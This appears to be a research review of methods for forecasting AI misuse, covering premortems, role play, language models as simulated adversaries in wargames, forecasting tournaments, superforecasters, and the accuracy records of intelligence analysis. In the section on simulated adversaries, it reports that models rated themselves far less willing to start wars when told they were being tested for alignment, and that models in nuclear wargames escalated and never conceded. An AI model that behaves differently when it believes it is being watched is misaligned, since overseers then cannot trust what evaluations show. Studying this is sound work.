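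In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students each used one of five procedures to assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. One of these, the premortem, reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the students had been too confident to begin with.

Lower confidence can improve or worsen a forecast. Suppose a team is 90% sure that its safeguards will hold for a year, and a premortem lowers this to 70%. The team's expected Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.25 if the true chance is 60%, but worsens from 0.09 to 0.13 if the true chance is 90%. People are often overconfident about their plans, so lowering their confidence will probably help on average, but Veinott (2020) notes that researchers have run few controlled, randomised experiments on ways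 of evaluating plans.

A premortem is most useful for finding kinds of misuse that are missing from the threat model. It can't show how common they are, and a vivid story about pensioners may make a rare crime seem common. A company could therefore use a premortem to list threats, then use other evidence to estimate how often each one occurs.

### Predicting decisions by acting them out

Role play has better evidence on accuracy, because researchers have compared its predictions with what people actually did. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) used eight real conflicts, including a strike threat by American football players, a takeover battle between two telephone companies and a 1975 dispute in which Iraq threatened to bomb a Syrian dam. Green disguised the names and asked participants to choose the most likely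 decision from a short list.

Some students made predictions using only their own judgement. Game theorists, who study strategic choices, also made predictions. Other students acted out the parts of the people in the conflict, and Green treated the decision they reached as their forecast.

| Conflict | Guessing | Students' own judgement | Game theorists | Students acting it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
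| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players' pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Selling appliances in supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Investment in new plants | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| One employee's pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
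| Average share correct | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role play gave the most accurate predictions in all eight conflicts. The game theorists did no better than the students who used their own judgement, and game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than those with less. When Green took the most common prediction from each method, role play was right in seven of the eight conflicts and the game theorists were right in three. Green also asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts how accurate they expected the methods to be, and their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role play.

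Analysts who want to predict an adversary often try to imagine themselves in the adversary's position. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2009) tested this approach on nine conflicts. Students who thought about the other parties' roles predicted correctly 33% of the time, and naval postgraduates, whom the paper counted as experts, did so 31% of the time. Guessing would have been correct 28% of the time, and acting out the roles gave correct predictions 60% of the time.

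The most likely reason for the difference is that each side's decision depends on what the other side does. For example, if a ransomware gang has locked a hospital's files, someone working alone to predict whether the hospital will pay must foresee the gang's demand, the hospital's offer, the gang's threat to publish patients' records and several moves after that. People acting out the negotiation only have to respond to the last move, and the other players may respond in ways nobody expected.

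One case in Green's earlier research fits this explanation. It concerned a drug company's policy and, as Green's participants read it, involved no interaction with another party. Armstrong's *Assessing Game Theory* (2002) reports that role play improved accuracy in five of the six original cases, all but this one. Green left it out of the later analysis because it had no interaction. This was reasonable for a study of conflicts, but it removed the only case in which role play did not improve accuracy.

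Acting out a conflict also takes more people per forecast. Green needed 50 students for ten runs of the dispute over one employee's pay grade. Pooling several people's opinions can improve a forecast, but it can't explain most of the gain here. In the supermarket case, only 15% of the students using their own judgement chose the right outcome, so a vote among them would usually have been wrong. Of the groups that acted out the conflict, 75% got it right.

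The sample of eight conflicts is also small, and Green wrote in 2005 that he could find no comparisons of this kind except his own and Armstrong's. In six of the eight cases, Green drew up the list of possible decisions after the conflict had ended, when it was already clear which outcome had to be on the list. The game theorists also seem not to have built formal models, so the study tested their knowledge rather than game theory itself.

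### Carrying role play over to criminals and terrorists

Green's players knew who the parties were, what they wanted and which decisions were possible, but an AI company often knows none of this. Many misuse questions are also about numbers, such as how many gangs will try a new model, and acting out one gang's decision doesn't show how many others will try it.

Role play should work best when the company is one of the parties. Suppose it closes a fraud gang's accounts. The gang might open new ones, switch to a downloadable model, hire people to write its messages or give up. One team could play the company and another the gang, each responding to the other's moves. If ten pairs of teams did this and the gang opened new accounts in seven of the role plays, the company would have a forecast that it could later check against what banned users do.

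But it shouldn't treat seven out of ten as a precise probability. Even if each run were a fair sample of what real gangs do, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

*Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) recommends choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. A student can probably imagine being a nurse who wants better pay more easily than a software engineer can imagine being a violent extremist. Professional wargames have this problem too. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Americans played China in a crisis over Taiwan. They attacked Taiwanese islands when AI ran the American side, but backed down when humans ran it and signalled more willingness to fight. The report warns that the players may have been mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. Fraud investigators, or former members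 of criminal or extremist groups, would probably make better players than a company's own staff.

Role play is least promising for predicting whether a lone terrorist will attempt a biological attack. The terrorist may not negotiate with anyone, which would leave little interaction to act out. The company may also not know the terrorist's aims or have listed the option the terrorist chooses. Role players can suggest options that the company has missed, but Green's 62% does not measure how accurately they would predict this decision.

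A company could test role play on crimes more directly by taking solved fraud cases, disguising the details as Green did, and checking whether groups acting them out predict what the criminals did next. Court records would show what the criminals did, although they cover only those whom the police caught.

### Language models as simulated adversaries

A language model can play the same part hundreds of times in a few hours, while human role players are expensive. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT 4.0 play Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. In the scenario, Russia anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to inspect it, the model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on Arctic crude oil exports and staged media footage.

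*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that the attachés and outside specialists on Russia recognised this mixture of pressure and deniability but found the model too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or contacted another country's leader privately, and it raised the pressure in small steps almost regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes part of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Vladimir Putin makes decisions. The specialists could judge only whether the behaviour looked plausible, because nobody knows what Russia would have done.

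Comparing models with human players gives a clearer measure, but still doesn't measure accuracy. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings as students who had played four crisis simulations at American universities. Each player chose economic, security and political actions from menus of three to six options. The models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, which is about as often as random choices from such menus would.

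The set-up may explain part of the fall. The students discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, whereas each model had to give its choices for both rounds in a single answer. The study also doesn't show how often two groups of students would have agreed. However, the models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation and contained little of the adversarial reasoning an analyst would want from a simulated enemy.

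The students were imitating governments, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that the models behave like real governments. An interviewee from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory told SIGNAL Media that how well models replicate a real adversary is a "much harder question" than how well they replicate people playing one.

In other games the models have been far more aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2024 simulation in which models ran eight imaginary countries and every model tended to escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their options included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. Behaviour also changed sharply with the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost all four of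 its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with a deadline. No people played, so Payne's games can't show whether human leaders would have conceded more.

The design of the game may produce some of this aggression. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis in which AI players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The cause remains uncertain because League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves while Payne's chose from a menu. The problem matters for misuse estimates because an analyst who tells a simulated terrorist to cause as many deaths as possible has already assumed the intent that the simulation might seem to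 reveal.

Running the same simulation a thousand times doesn't correct for the model's biases, because every run shares them. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model playing a terrorist might similarly repeat famous attacks from its training data and miss the new methods that a company most needs to anticipate.

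Small changes in wording can also alter a simulated adversary's priorities. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, while varying five facts, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Adding one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values cut the average rating from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing.

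The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models. With it, the chance of success had the largest effect on only eight, and the number of civilian victims had the largest effect on the other 12. If the same pattern holds for simulated criminals, an AI company using them to estimate whether stronger defences would deter a criminal could get a different answer depending on whether the prompt mentions a test.

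*VirtualCrime* (2026) has one language model play an attacker and another act as judge. The attacker's prompt describes a security simulation and instructs the model to reach its objective in as few turns as possible. This suits the project's purpose of measuring what models can do, but it would suit a forecast less well, because real criminals may be lazy, frightened or content with an easier target.

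Analysts could try to fix this by describing the criminal's personality to the model, but that didn't work in an earlier test. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a US–China crisis in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. Lamparth and colleagues then described every member of some simulated teams as a strict pacifist, and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath. The descriptions made no statistically significant difference to any model's choices. Newer models may follow such descriptions better, and a company can check by giving its model opposite personalities and seeing whether its decisions change.

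Developers can also train a model on records of real behaviour. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an exercise for members of two congressional committees, Beijing was played by an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such records could make a simulated adversary depend less on a prompt writer's guesses. But they include only operations that someone discovered, so a model trained on them may learn the habits of attackers who get caught.

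## Forecasting tournaments: superforecasters, training and aggregation

Researchers have tested pooled forecasts on a much larger scale than ACH and role play, whose trials used a few problems and, at most, a few hundred people. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with hundreds of questions. According to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, IARPA chose five teams from universities and industry to look for new ways to generate accurate forecasts.

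### The questions, the volunteers and the scores

The five teams and a control group gave probabilities for mostly political events between a month and a year ahead. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, notes that the organisers picked questions with reasonable probabilities between 10% and 90%.

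IARPA used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer instead of only for "yes". On a yes-or-no question this is double the score described earlier, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the worst score is 2.

The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the tournament with thousands of volunteers recruited online. The volunteers' average age was 40, 83% were men, 74% were American and more than half had postgraduate training. The project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, which seems to mean that its Brier scores were that much lower. In the second year, the best volunteer had a Brier score of 0.14, while random guessing would have scored 0.53.

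A 60% improvement in Brier score is smaller than it sounds. A forecaster who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.32, which was about average in this tournament. A forecaster who always says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores 0.13, which is 59% lower.

### Training, teams and selection

The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module of about an hour, which taught them to think in probabilities, start from base rates, average different opinions and watch for common biases. The trained volunteers were more accurate than the others in all four years. They made more predictions per question, so some of the gain may have come from extra effort, but Kokotajlo concludes that the training also improved accuracy directly.

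The most useful part of the training seems to have been the advice on base rates. Trained volunteers labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and only the use of comparison classes was associated with significantly better forecasts. Comparison classes are sets of similar past cases that show how often something happens. ACH has no step for using base rates. An earlier, smaller tournament, which Tetlock ran from 1987 to 2003, also suggests that history is a strong guide, because extending the recent trend in each case beat all the human experts.

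Working together helped too. Kokotajlo collects several estimates of how much, most of them from Tetlock.

| Comparison | Reduction in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Teams, compared with individuals | 23% |
| Ordinary teams, compared with the pooled forecasts of a crowd | about 10% |
| Prediction markets, compared with ordinary teams | about 20% |
| Teams of superforecasters, compared with prediction markets | 15% to 30% |

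In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the share price serves as the group's probability for that event. If the three comparisons that start from the crowd can be multiplied together, teams of superforecasters had Brier scores 39% to 50% lower than the crowd's. The comparisons are rough estimates and may not all cover the same questions.

Superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of the project's volunteers each year. The project put them on teams together the following year, and about 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been due to luck alone, only about 2% would have kept it. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

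Part of this advantage may have come from superforecasters' better teammates and special discussion forums. But accuracy also persisted among ordinary volunteers. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65. A statistical model that used intelligence, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork and effort predicted accuracy about as well (0.64). An organisation can therefore find good forecasters from their past scores, without psychological tests, if it has enough questions that resolve.

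Good forecasters also benefit from using precise probabilities. Superforecasters' predictions became less accurate when researchers rounded them. Kokotajlo originally reported this for rounding to the nearest five percentage points, and later added that the correct figure may be ten. Both are much narrower than the 25-point range that ODNI assigns to "likely". Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) list finer probability scales as one of four ways to improve forecasts, along with better forecasters, psychological interventions and better algorithms.

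### Averaging forecasts and pushing the average

The algorithms combine many forecasts into one. Averaging also helped the analysts in the ACH trial, but the average of several good forecasts is often too cautious.

Suppose three forecasters estimate the chance that a particular fraud gang will use a new voice model this year. Each starts at 50%, then learns something the other two don't know. Their new estimates are 60%, 70% and 80%, which average 70%. The three clues multiplied the starting odds of 1 to 1 by 1.5, 2.33 and 4. Someone who knew all three clues would apply all three multipliers and get odds of 14 to 1, or 93%. Each forecaster stayed closer to 50% because each knew only one of the clues.

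Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50%. A common method raises the odds to a power, *a*:

odds after the push = (odds of the average)^*a*

An average of 70% has odds of 2.33, which stay the same if *a* is 1. If *a* is 2, the odds become 5.44, or 84%. If *a* is 3, they become 12.7, or 93%, which is almost exactly what someone with all three clues would say.

The right power depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If all three had read the same newspaper article and differed only in how they interpreted it, the true chance might be 70%, and using a power of 2 would worsen the expected Brier score, on the 0-to-1 scale, from 0.210 to 0.231. If their information was separate and the true chance was 93%, a power of 2 would improve the score from 0.117 to 0.070.

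When forecasters share information, their combined forecast therefore needs less adjustment. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, write that aggregation algorithms generally don't make superforecasters much more accurate. One likely reason is that superforecasters discuss the questions with each other, so each already knows much of what the others know.

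Pushing an average forecast away from 50% can make it much less accurate when an event is rare. Suppose 1% of fraud gangs adopt any new tool in its first year, and three analysts each have an independent clue that raises their estimate for one gang to 5%. The average is 5%, and squaring its odds pushes it down to 0.3%. But someone who knew all three clues would raise the estimate to 59%. The analysts could avoid this mistake by pushing the average away from the 1% base rate instead, but they would need to know that rate.

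The Good Judgment Project was less exposed to this problem because its questions had reasonable answers between 10% and 90%. It could also use a large record of resolved questions to choose the power. Its most accurate formula, All Surveys Logit, took the latest forecasts from selected volunteers, weighted them by past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, and extremized the result. An AI company with no scored forecasts would have to guess the power, so a plain average would be safer.

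### Did superforecasters beat analysts with secret information?

In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret data. The comparison became a popular argument for using superforecasters instead of experts.

People who repeat the claim often cite a later paper by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's programme manager, and colleagues. It can't have been Ignatius's source, because fewer than 20% of its questions had resolved when he wrote. Goldstein's team compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market open only to US intelligence analysts on a classified network, using 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's average Brier score was 0.15, about 35% better than the analysts' 0.23.

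But the project's score came from All Surveys Logit, which pooled superforecasters' estimates with those of many ordinary volunteers. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say there was no superforecaster market that year to compare with the analysts' market, and admit that imprecise wording on their company's website added to the confusion. The following year, a superforecaster market did about as well as All Surveys Logit. That suggests superforecasters would have beaten the analysts' market too, but nobody compared the two directly.

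The way the project combined its forecasts may explain much of the gap. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities and Yagudin (2022), notes that in the paper a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market, the project's own prediction market did about as well, and only the project's best formulas for combining forecasts did much better. Nobody applied these formulas to the analysts' probabilities, which might have improved just as much.

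A market's design also affects its accuracy. In a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that a market in which an automated trader always offers a price was more accurate than one in which participants trade with each other. Technicalities and Yagudin suspect that having few trades also made the analysts' market less accurate.

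Goldstein's team picked All Surveys Logit after seeing the results, which can make a method look more accurate than it is. This probably matters little, because several of the project's other formulas were within 2% of it. A bigger uncertainty is whether the analysts had expertise in the questions they answered. They chose their own questions, and a specialist on East Africa may have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

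Surprisingly, volunteers without secret information, trading in their own market, still roughly matched analysts who had it. This doesn't show that outsiders would estimate misuse as well as an AI company's staff, because the company's logs may be far more informative about its users than secret reports are about world politics. There is little evidence on other kinds of experts. Technicalities and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3% better.

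### Written reports against a prediction market

Most intelligence analysts write reports instead of trading in prediction markets. In 2018 Stastny and Lehner compared the accuracy of the two. They turned 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports into questions and put them to the analysts' prediction market. Five experienced analysts read the reports and estimated the probability that the reports implied for each question. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points from the outcome and the reports' were 42 points away.

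The market had newer information because the questions were posted 13 to 237 days after the reports came out, but its lead did not grow with the delay. When the readers adjusted their estimates for recent events, the average error fell only to 39 points.

David Mandel, who co-authored the ACH trials, argued that the study measured the readers as much as the reports. Each reader made a personal forecast before reading a report and estimating what it implied. Readers whose own forecasts were more accurate also seemed to find more accurate forecasts in the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five readers. Their personal forecasts, which each made alone, were about as accurate as the market's.

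Mandel's objection is strong enough that the study can't settle whether a market beats traditional analysis. A fairer test would give the same questions to a market and to analysts working in their usual way, and have those analysts state their own probabilities.

The study gives stronger evidence that readers interpret vague language differently. For 83 questions, at least two analysts estimated the probability that the same report implied, and on 22 of those questions their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

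Readers still seem to have learned from the reports' analysis, even when they rejected the forecasts. In 37 cases a reader's own forecast moved in the opposite direction from the report's apparent conclusion, and 32 of those moves made the forecast more accurate. A company could likewise combine a written threat model with separate numerical forecasts.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast ordinary tournament questions about as well as the best people. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions whose answers aren't known when the forecasters respond. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached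 parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above superforecasters on prediction-market questions.

This happened sooner than many forecasters expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey, published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark's superforecaster score by 2028.

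That score comes from a single round in July 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences in difficulty between old and new questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in that round worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its objection is consistent with the tournament's evidence that teams help. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

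AI systems may also rely on other people's forecasts. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction platforms, and forecasters see the market's price for each. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did worse than the price provided. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no entry clearly beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

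Dominus also compared the benchmark's own simpler models with and without the market price, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by copying it. These models lacked the search tools of the leading systems, so their scores understate what AI can do. But few misuse questions have a market price, so a company would need to test an AI forecaster without one.

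Live tournaments avoid the problem of an old human score. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

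Selecting good forecasters mattered for the bots too. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question worse than the professionals, so including the weaker bots in the average erased about 60% of the progress since the second quarter of 2025.

Bots and people also compete in the site's Metaculus Cup, which has about 50 questions a season. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second in spring 2026 and an AI system came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, partway through the summer cup, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. Luck has a large effect on the rankings because there are so few questions.

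AI forecasters are much cheaper and faster than a team of superforecasters, so a company could ask them hundreds of questions about its threat model. Many of those questions would be conditional, such as how much fraud would follow if the company removed a safeguard. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below top superforecasters on conditional questions.

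Even a good conditional forecast may not show what effect a safeguard has. A company is more likely to remove a safeguard when it sees little fraud, so a forecaster could correctly predict low fraud after removal even though the removal increases fraud. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can tell cause from coincidence, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

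### What the questions had in common

Most tournament questions resolve within months. IARPA's questions covered events less than a year ahead, and the 297 questions Metaculus put to 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament were all about events between January and May. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five or ten. A company that releases an open-weight model needs to think about misuse over those longer periods.

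The tournament questions also had clear answers, usually because the events were public. In one example from Stastny and Lehner, a clash between two groups counts only if it kills at least 100 people within a week and a major news source confirms it. Under a similar rule, AI-assisted fraud would not count if it went unnoticed or nobody traced it to AI. Forecasters who learned from that feedback would get better at predicting detection, and might get worse at predicting the fraud itself.

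IARPA's questions also left out events with a reasonable probability below 10%, so a superforecaster's record there doesn't show whether that person can tell a one-in-100 risk from a one-in-10,000 risk. In about half of ForecastBench's market questions, the price is within five points of 0% or 100%, but the market has usually almost settled those questions already, and a forecaster can do well by agreeing with it. Forecasters have no such nearly settled estimate to agree with when they judge the chance that a terrorist will use a new model to make a weapon.

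## Past intelligence assessments checked against events

Tournament organisers choose questions that they will be able to score, whereas intelligence analysts write about whatever their government needs to know. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track their accuracy, and so do not know how good their forecasts are or in which direction they tend to err. One Canadian unit does track its accuracy.

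### Canadian forecasts from 2005 to 2011

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government. In the internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast one of nine probabilities from 0 to 100%. For example, they gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Outside experts then determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had a clear outcome.

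The analysts did well. Their probabilities were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Using the share of events that happened as the forecast for every case would have scored 0.240.

The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities typically differed by about 13 percentage points from how often the events happened, mostly because they were too close to 50%. The analysts were most cautious on the harder forecasts and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that analysts are cautious because they must defend every judgement to managers and sceptical readers but get no feedback on how often they are right.

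Mandel and Barnes corrected the forecasts with the extremizing formula that tournament researchers use. With the best exponent, 2.2, the formula turns 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. This cut the typical gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies from 13 points to 4. Simply moving each forecast to the nearest suitable point on the unit's own scale cut it to 5. The Brier score would improve only from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the analysts were already good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, which the formula doesn't change.

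The true gain would probably be smaller, because Mandel and Barnes chose the power using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. Adopting it would be especially risky for rare, severe kinds of misuse. The formula turns a 10% chance into 0.8%, and the simpler version turns it into zero, so a company that used either could drop a serious threat from its list.

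Easy questions would make these good scores less impressive, but the analysts did nearly as well on the forecasts that experts classed as harder. They had rated an event that happened as more likely than one that did not about 97% of the time among the easier forecasts and 91% among the harder ones. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), Mandel and Barnes scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". They again found that analysts were accurate but underconfident, and found no support for the idea that easy topics explained the results.

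But Mandel and Barnes did not compare the analysts with a simple rule such as "nothing will change", and a similar rule beat the human experts in Tetlock's earlier tournament. Most countries do not start a war in any given six months, and most presidents stay in office, so someone who knew nothing about the region could score well by giving 5% to every war and 95% to every president's survival. The benchmark of 0.240 is much easier to beat because it uses the same probability for both kinds of event.

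The analysts also decided what to forecast. Mandel and Barnes did not score the unit's explanations (25% of its judgements) or its conditional forecasts (15%). A company deciding whether to add a safeguard needs conditional forecasts. About a fifth of the numerical forecasts were too vague for the experts to say clearly whether they had come true. Counting these as partly right or unknown raised the average score only to 0.090.

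Mandel and Barnes do not report whether the analysts used ACH or any other structured technique, so the results can't be attributed to one. The analysts did write down numerical probabilities, managers reviewed each forecast, and colleagues commented before a report went out. An AI company could copy all three practices, but there was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the results.

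### Reports with and without structured techniques

Artner, Girven and Bruce compared reports that used structured analytic techniques with reports that did not. They read 63 reports from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Intelligence Council, and found signs of a structured technique in only 18. At least ten of the 18 used alternative scenarios, in which analysts describe several ways a situation could develop.

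Most of the reports that used no structured technique predicted a single outcome, usually that current trends would continue, and did not question the assumptions behind it. The reports that used one covered more outcomes and explained what might cause them. Part of this difference exists by definition, since a report built on alternative scenarios has to contain several outcomes.

The analysts also chose whether to use a technique, so reports with and without one may have differed in topic and deadline. The reviewers could see which reports used a technique and judged quality by their own opinion. One of them, James Bruce, had taught with Heuer. They thought many reports without a technique were excellent.

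Artner and colleagues did not score accuracy. Doing so would require reviewers to know the right answer, and a careless scoring system could reward easy predictions and punish analysts who tackled hard questions. The researchers suggest choosing questions that the agencies could not answer at the time but can answer now, such as the properties of a secret weapon that an army later used in battle. Reviewers could then check whether a technique had led analysts towards the right answer.

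Considering more outcomes does not seem to improve accuracy by itself. In RIEAS's *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* (2025), Gideon Manger and Sanne van der Weide scored 105 forecasts against what happened. The forecasts came from a training course for Dutch military intelligence analysts, all of whom learned structured techniques. Manger and van der Weide also rated each report on seven of ODNI's tradecraft standards. Reports with higher ratings tended to have lower, meaning more accurate, Brier scores (correlation −0.36). But the rating for considering alternatives was not significantly correlated with the Brier score.

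The link came from three other standards: expressing uncertainty, arguing logically and describing the key factors behind events. The last is doubtful evidence because raters who know how events turned out can more easily recognise the key factors.

About a quarter of the Dutch reports gave the event an even chance, but it happened in only 28% of those cases. These reports also had lower ratings than the successful forecasts. Some trainees may have written "even chance" when they meant they did not know. A company that collects probabilities could offer "don't know" as a separate answer.

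### Iraq, Team B and the Soviet biological programme

Famous intelligence failures can show where the reasoning went wrong and whether a technique would have helped. But because people remember them for being failures, they can't show how often a technique works.

In October 2002, US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In a passage that RAND's Treverton and Gabbard quote, a Senate committee concluded that most of the major judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports. Analysts had filled gaps in their evidence about capability with their beliefs about intent. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons and deceived inspectors before, so analysts took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

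The committee also found that the agencies had not used their formal procedures for challenging assumptions. ACH might have shown that much of the evidence also fitted the possibility that Iraq had destroyed its weapons but wanted its enemies to remain unsure. Analysts would have had to think of that explanation first, and Iraq's history made it look unlikely. A careful analyst might have gone from 95% sure that Iraq had the weapons to 70% sure. That would have cut the Brier penalty from 0.90 to 0.49, but the analyst would still have thought the weapons probably existed.

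In the 1976 Team B exercise, the CIA used a structured technique in which it gave outside specialists access to its secret files so that they could write a rival assessment of the Soviet Union. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, accused the CIA of judging intentions from weapons counts and of assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union wanted military superiority and was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

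Team B's criticism of the CIA's method was reasonable, but its own estimates of Soviet capability were poor. It suggested that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, and the real number was less than half that. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that one might already be in secret use. A CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had overstated how fast Soviet nuclear forces would modernise, so Team B had pushed for higher estimates when the existing ones were already too high.

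These critics were sincere, so Nemeth's objection to devil's advocates does not apply to them. The problem was that the organisers had chosen people already known to take a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did, and nobody formed another team to argue that the CIA was overestimating it. An AI company that recruits outside critics should check whether they all lean the same way.

By contrast, the West underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning these weapons, then kept up a secret programme for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes and production sites that worked under civilian cover. The West learned the programme's full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Even then, according to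 the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010), Soviet leaders rebuffed American and British protests.

Western and Soviet officials misread each other's intentions. A senior British official called the biological threat nebulous by 1979, the year anthrax escaped in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to give up its biological weapons, as it had done in 1969.

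Heuer's course on deception came after 1984, too late for those early judgements. Using ACH could have led analysts to consider a programme hidden in civilian institutes, and Bayes' rule would have shown them how little the lack of evidence proved. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a hidden programme at 30%, and the chance that spies would expose such a programme at 20%. If the spies find nothing, the analyst's estimate should fall only to 26%.

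No technique could have revealed how many institutes there were, because that information had to come from defectors. Even the defectors knew little about intent. According to a National Defense University paper, staff of Biopreparat, the programme's civilian arm, were not cleared to know about high-level decisions, including the strategy for using the weapons.

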